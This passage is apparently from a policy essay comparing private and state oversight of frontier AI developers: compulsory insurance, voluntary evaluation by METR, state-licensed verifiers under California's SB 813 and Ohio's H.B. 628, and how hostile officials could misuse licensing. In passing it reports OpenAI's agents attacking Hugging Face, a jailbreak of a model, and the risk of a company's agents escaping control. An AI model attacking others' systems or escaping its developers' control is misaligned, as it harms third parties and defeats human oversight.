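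Insurers have even less to work with on frontier AI, since no developer has yet caused a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues, who want more AI insurance, accept that insurers still lack the models needed to estimate AI's largest risks. Trout answers the pricing objection partly with case studies of how insurers handled cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Nuclear power is the closest comparison, because its insurers also began with few accidents to study and relied on engineers' inspections. But engineers understood reactor failures much better than anyone now understands frontier models. An AI insurer would have to hire the same scarce experts as METR and would need similar access to the companies.

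Compulsory insurance deals better with developers that could not pay for a disaster they caused. A company with $10 billion in assets has little more financial reason to avoid causing $100 billion of damage than $10 billion, because either would bankrupt it. Insurance makes it pay in advance, through a premium that reflects the damage it could cause, up to the policy's limit. This matters most for smaller developers. A very rich company could pay for many accidents itself, so the case for insuring it rests more on other problems Trout identifies, such as the race for market share and overconfident founders.

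All this assumes a court would hold the developer responsible. If the law protected developers from lawsuits, as Ball proposed in cases of misuse by customers, the insurer would have fewer claims to pay and less reason to prevent accidents. Trout finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party pay for a catastrophe without requiring victims to prove negligence.

In 2026 the market was moving the other way. CSIS describes insurers adding AI exclusions to their policies because they cannot see which models their clients use, what the clients use them for, or whether the safety controls that clients describe exist. A few start-ups sell AI cover, and an employee of one of them wrote the LawAI post on private regulation. Trout does not expect a specialised catastrophe insurer to appear unless the government requires developers to buy such cover.

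If the government required insurance before anyone was willing to sell it, the rule would amount to a ban. Even if insurance were available, an insurer's refusal to cover a developer would have the same effect as refusing it a licence. A mutual owned by the leading developers could use that power to keep out a competitor, either by refusing to cover it or by charging so much that it gave up. The officials who set the minimum amount of cover would have similar power over the whole industry, since they could set it too low to matter or higher than any insurer would provide.

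## What can private oversight not do without the state?

Compulsory insurance would put officials back in charge of a private system, so someone who distrusts them might prefer to leave the state out altogether. Events in 2026 support that position. METR gained access to several leading companies without any legal power, and it raised more money than the government's testing center. It also published critical findings while the center was withholding reports. So few companies are at the frontier that voluntary agreements could cover most of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the September accord with the White House, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If developers already accept outside scrutiny, involving the state may mainly add the danger of abuse.

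Even Dean Ball, who wants private bodies to do most of the oversight, would have the government license them. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he complained that Americans currently "rely on faith in the frontier labs".

### Companies that do not join

Signing the accord commits a company to very little. The accord calls for internal controls, outside assessments and a board committee to review progress, but it has no enforcement mechanism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that it doesn't define who may do the assessments or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the criticism is correct. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, leave the biggest risks out of the audit, and still claim to have kept its promise.

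Some companies may not go even that far. METR's spring assessment named Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not SpaceX's xAI, one of the four leading American developers. Companies could withdraw from the assessment without announcing it, so the public can infer little from xAI's absence.

Gillian Hadfield helped to invent regulatory markets, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, they argue that only a government can set a minimum standard for everyone. Such a standard also protects careful developers. Suppose thorough testing delays each model by six weeks. A company that tests when its rivals don't gives them a six-week head start at every release, but if the law makes all of them wait, none falls behind by testing.

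A foreign developer has even less reason than an American one to let an American nonprofit inspect its models. A government can at least bar a foreign model from its own market. Nobody can do much about a model once its developer has published it for download, because anyone can copy it, strip out its safeguards and run it on private machines. But unlike a private overseer, a government can require testing before publication and prosecute people who misuse the model later.

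Supporters of private oversight reply that companies can face strong pressure to join even without a law. Insurers could refuse cover, investors could ask for an audit, customers could demand a certificate, and cloud providers could refuse to run an unverified model. Such pressure already works in ordinary software security, where many businesses will not buy a service until the seller produces a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the seller's controls. Desai describes a new product from an accountants' association and the start-up AIUC that combines this report with a certificate for AI agents. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter.

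There is much less evidence that such pressure works on frontier developers. No insurer is publicly known to have made one change its behaviour, and many insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Investors in Anthropic's public offering received a warning about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball, but securities law requires companies to disclose important risks. Even the Pentagon, a customer with unusual power, got only part of what it wanted from Anthropic. The company gave up some of its limits on military use but accepted sanctions rather than drop those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic's cloud computing and has invested in it, responded to the jailbreak in Fable 5 by warning officials, whose export controls took the model offline.

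Public alarm has done more. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside investigators in, and both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training. But this pressure came only after an attack, and it works best on companies that care about their reputation with the American public. The developers most likely to stay outside a private oversight scheme may not be among them.

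### What only governments know

Some dangers are hard to test for without government secrets. To check whether a model gives accurate help with a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to compare its answers with information that only people with security clearances may see. Intelligence agencies may also know which foreign groups are trying to misuse a model and how much those groups can already do without it. A nonprofit could not by itself assemble a group of experts from across the government. CAISI's May agreements with developers let such experts join its evaluations through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

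Private evaluators can hire people with clearances, as RAND does, but the government grants those clearances and can withdraw them. Secrecy also makes official oversight harder to use. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) says the voluntary testing framework the White House finished in August has a classified threshold. Before officials briefed the largest developers, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefing might struggle to decide whether to opt in. On 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

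Leaving the government out weakens oversight most for weapons and cyberattacks. It matters less for the danger that a company's own agents escape control, because most of the evidence about that danger is inside the company. Private evaluators have obtained some internal information that officials lack, such as the figures METR studied at Anthropic.

### Who may accept a risk for the public?

Suppose two excellent evaluators agree that a model will speed up drug research and add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. Their measurements don't determine whether the company should release it, because the attack could kill people who never agreed to the risk and would gain nothing from the drugs.

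Hadfield and Freedman consider this a choice about values that only a government can legitimately make. A private body that sets a standard "speaks for its members", they write, whereas a government can speak for a public decision. Their historical examples of private success include the General Time Convention, through which American railways set up time zones, and the groups that coordinated the internet's technical rules. Nearly everyone gains from using the same clock, so those groups did not have to decide who should bear a danger. Fire safety does involve such decisions. A private association writes the fire codes, but state fire marshals give them legal force by adopting them.

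However, a government can also make these choices without consulting the public. Officials wrote the testing framework in private, and the September accord came out of a meeting between Trump and company heads, without a vote in Congress. Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac survey of more than 1,500 American adults in which nearly 70% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. A person can want more regulation and still distrust the officials who would carry it out.

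A reader of Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, compared the problem to elections. Most people agree that fraud is wrong, but many political crises begin when some of them stop trusting the people who count the votes. Similarly, accelerationists may distrust METR, and safety advocates may distrust an office that answers to Trump, even if both do careful work.

Private evaluators can avoid part of this problem by reporting how large a risk is and leaving others to decide whether it is acceptable. Even this involves judgment, because evaluators must choose which risks to study. One that studies only catastrophes, for example, has chosen to leave other harms to someone else. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy, 2026) notes that experts disagree about which risks matter most and find it very hard to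 build tests that reliably measure what they intend.

### Does private oversight weaken the state?

In summer 2025, AI policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that once private bodies do the detailed work of oversight, lawmakers have less reason to understand AI or stay in touch with experts. But only the state has the authority to stop a company in an emergency. If officials have lost touch by then, they will use that authority badly.

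Ball answers that agencies lack the skill anyway. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he sees society as an "information processing system" in which everyone helps work out how to handle a new technology, and he thinks a small group of officials cannot match that. The federal testing center was already short of money and staff before anyone had licensed a private AI regulator, so private oversight did not cause those shortages. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR and has several times the budget of the American testing center, which suggests that a government can build its own expertise while supporting private evaluators.

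But private bodies are short of skilled people too. Illinois has ordered audits from a profession that does not yet exist, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026). *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five proposals for governing AI, from sources as different as OpenAI and the California legislature, and found that most depend on a supply of AI talent. Private regulators and agencies would compete for the same few people. If private regulators outbid the agencies, Leicht's fear could come true even if no legislator wanted it to.

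Leicht's other objection is that the scheme gives its supporters a reason to leave bad liability law alone. The original SB 813 offered certified developers protection from liability, which is attractive only if they fear lawsuits. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $40 million a year. It would pay $20 million for a certificate that removes that cost. If legislators reformed the law so that a responsible developer expected to lose only $10 million, it would no longer buy the certificate at that price. Leicht also doubts that lawsuits would restrain founders who think they are about to transform the world, since a court case years later would seem trivial to them.

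California removed the liability protection before enacting SB 813, so this objection no longer applies there. It applies strongly to the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which legislators have introduced but not passed. Under the bill, courts would presume that a developer is not liable if a licensed IVO had verified its model against the risk that caused the injury. To overcome the presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer's misconduct, such as recklessness or hiding a new risk from the IVO, had caused the harm.

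Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers cannot price AI risk until governments settle who pays for which harms. Clearer liability rules would therefore help insurers act as private regulators, even if those rules made Ohio's protection less attractive.

Hadfield and Freedman also warn that self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules by making companies look accountable. The evidence so far is mixed. Trump still opposed federal legislation after the accord, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Earlier that month OpenAI had backed California's two auditing laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI also accepts voluntary evaluation, so at least one company publicly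 supports both.

### How officials could turn on private regulators

Officials who have a role in private oversight can misuse it if they are hostile. Ohio's bill shows how this could happen because it sets out the state attorney general's powers in detail. Suppose Plumb, the invented verifier from the earlier example, has an Ohio licence and has verified Alder's model against cyberattacks, and a new attorney general dislikes Alder's politics.

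The attorney general could have refused Plumb a licence, because the bill says only that officials "may" license a qualified applicant. Revoking the licence would not be much harder. Plumb may start using a better test as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to reject the change. After a rejection, Plumb has 30 days to revise its plan. The attorney general must also revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods have become obsolete. An unfriendly official could therefore reject the new test and later revoke the licence because the old one was out of date. A separate clause would let a friendlier official give Plumb time to fix the problem.

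Once Plumb lost its licence, Alder would lose its legal protection against later injuries, even if nobody had accused Alder of anything. The bill limits the harm, since no developer needs verification to operate in Ohio. It also ties verifiers' standards to preventing personal injury and property damage, and a court could use that wording to reject an added requirement about political bias.

California's law gives officials a looser reason to end an IVO's designation. The state agency must consider doing so for conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of the IVO, according to the text in GovBuddy. If METR became an IVO, an official who disliked effective altruism could point to its donors, and one who disliked the industry could point to its free computing. Losing the designation would do METR little harm, however, because developers in the state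 don't need an IVO.

A hostile government could also change what private regulators have to enforce while leaving their licences in place. Hadfield and Freedman give biological risk, child safety and disinformation as examples of outcomes a government might set. Rules on disinformation would alarm people who think the old safety institute was policing speech. A later administration could replace those rules with its own idea of neutrality, which verifiers would have to apply to keep their licences.

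An evaluator without a licence is harder to attack, but state attorneys general supervise charities and could still demand a nonprofit's records or sue it. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump plans a 10-person board on AI safety, so even the voluntary accord may get an official overseer. In California, unlicensed evaluators will also be able to do less once auditors must register, starting in 2029. METR could still test a model for dangerous abilities, but it would probably need to register before auditing whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires.

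Officials can also punish a company for cooperating, and an honest evaluation may give them an excuse. Amazon's warning about a jailbreak, for example, came before the June export controls. A developer that remembers those 18 days might show outsiders less. But a published assessment could also help a developer defend itself. Officials would have found it harder to justify a ban if an independent evaluator had already rated the jailbreak as minor.

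### Three designs compared

Private schemes give officials different amounts of new power. The table leaves out contracts, export controls and ordinary investigations, because officials have those under every design.

| | Voluntary evaluation | State-licensed IVOs | Federally supervised SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials choose the overseers? | No | Yes, by granting or revoking licences | Partly, if they can veto board members |
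| Can they change the standards? | No | Often, through the licence conditions | Yes, by rejecting rules and perhaps editing them |
| Whom can they harm through the scheme? | Nobody directly | Verifiers and their clients in that state | Every member at once |
| What happens to a developer that refuses? | Nothing | It loses legal benefits, or breaks the law if joining is compulsory | It could lose access to the US market |

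Voluntary evaluation gives the most protection from officials but has the least power over companies. A federally supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) has the most power over companies, but it gives the least protection from officials because it needs a government to enforce its decisions.

Two other readers of Ball's newsletter argued over this. One insisted that somebody, presumably the government, has to decide who gets the capabilities that matter most for national security. The other replied that this makes sense only if an administration uses its judgment "consistently, fairly, and transparently", and asked whether anyone would describe the current administration that way.

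Someone who fears that officials will do too little would compare these systems differently. Officials who wanted no oversight could stall both the licensing system and the SRO by not granting licences or approving the SRO's rules. Voluntary evaluators could continue as long as developers still gave them access.

Legislators can ease the trade-off by making audits compulsory without giving officials the power to approve each model. Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on what auditors may see and what becomes public, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. METR cannot compel a company to accept an examination, but this law can. Officials could still enforce it more strictly against companies they dislike, and the audit requirement would not by itself stop the release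 of a model in which an auditor found a serious danger.

### Would several licensing governments help?

Hadfield and Freedman suggest a "trusted network" in which a government would accept verification by an IVO licensed anywhere in the network. They mainly want it to help places that cannot afford their own regulator. The network would also make it harder for one hostile official to shut out an honest verifier, but it could let in a weak verifier.

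Suppose three states license verifiers independently, and each has a 30% chance of refusing good ones for political reasons and a 20% chance of licensing weak ones. The overall chance of each error then depends on how many licences a verifier needs.

| Licences needed | A good verifier is shut out | A weak verifier gets in |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a particular state | 30% | 20% |
| One, from any of the three | 3% | 49% |
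| Two of the three | 22% | 10% |
| All three | 66% | 1% |

If a licence from any one state is enough, verifiers are well protected, but developers could look for the most lenient state. Requiring licences from two of the three states protects verifiers better than relying on a single state, and also guards better against leniency. This advantage would shrink if the states shared the same politics, since one election could change all of them.

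More states are taking an interest in licensing. Connecticut has its pilot, and the Minnesota Legislature received a bill to license IVOs. Virginia's study could lead to a bill in early 2027. But these schemes do not yet form a network. Ohio's bill would recognise only verifiers licensed by its own attorney general. California tells its agency to reuse audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, which could be a first step towards mutual recognition.

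Ball likes states to experiment, and has praised the similar transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois. He worries more about laws such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services, which could leave companies with unrelated duties in different states. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because it expected California's standards to diverge from international ones. It wanted the state to rely on existing international accreditation, which would leave a governor or attorney general less power to decide who counts as competent. It also preferred that companies assess their own impact rather than undergo third-party audits, and feared that California's voluntary audits would become expected in practice because courts could consider them.

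If other countries licensed verifiers, some verifiers would be beyond a US president's control, but the American developers they examine would not. Congress could override licences issued by US states. Federal officials could still cancel a developer's contracts or restrict its exports, no matter how many licences its verifier held.
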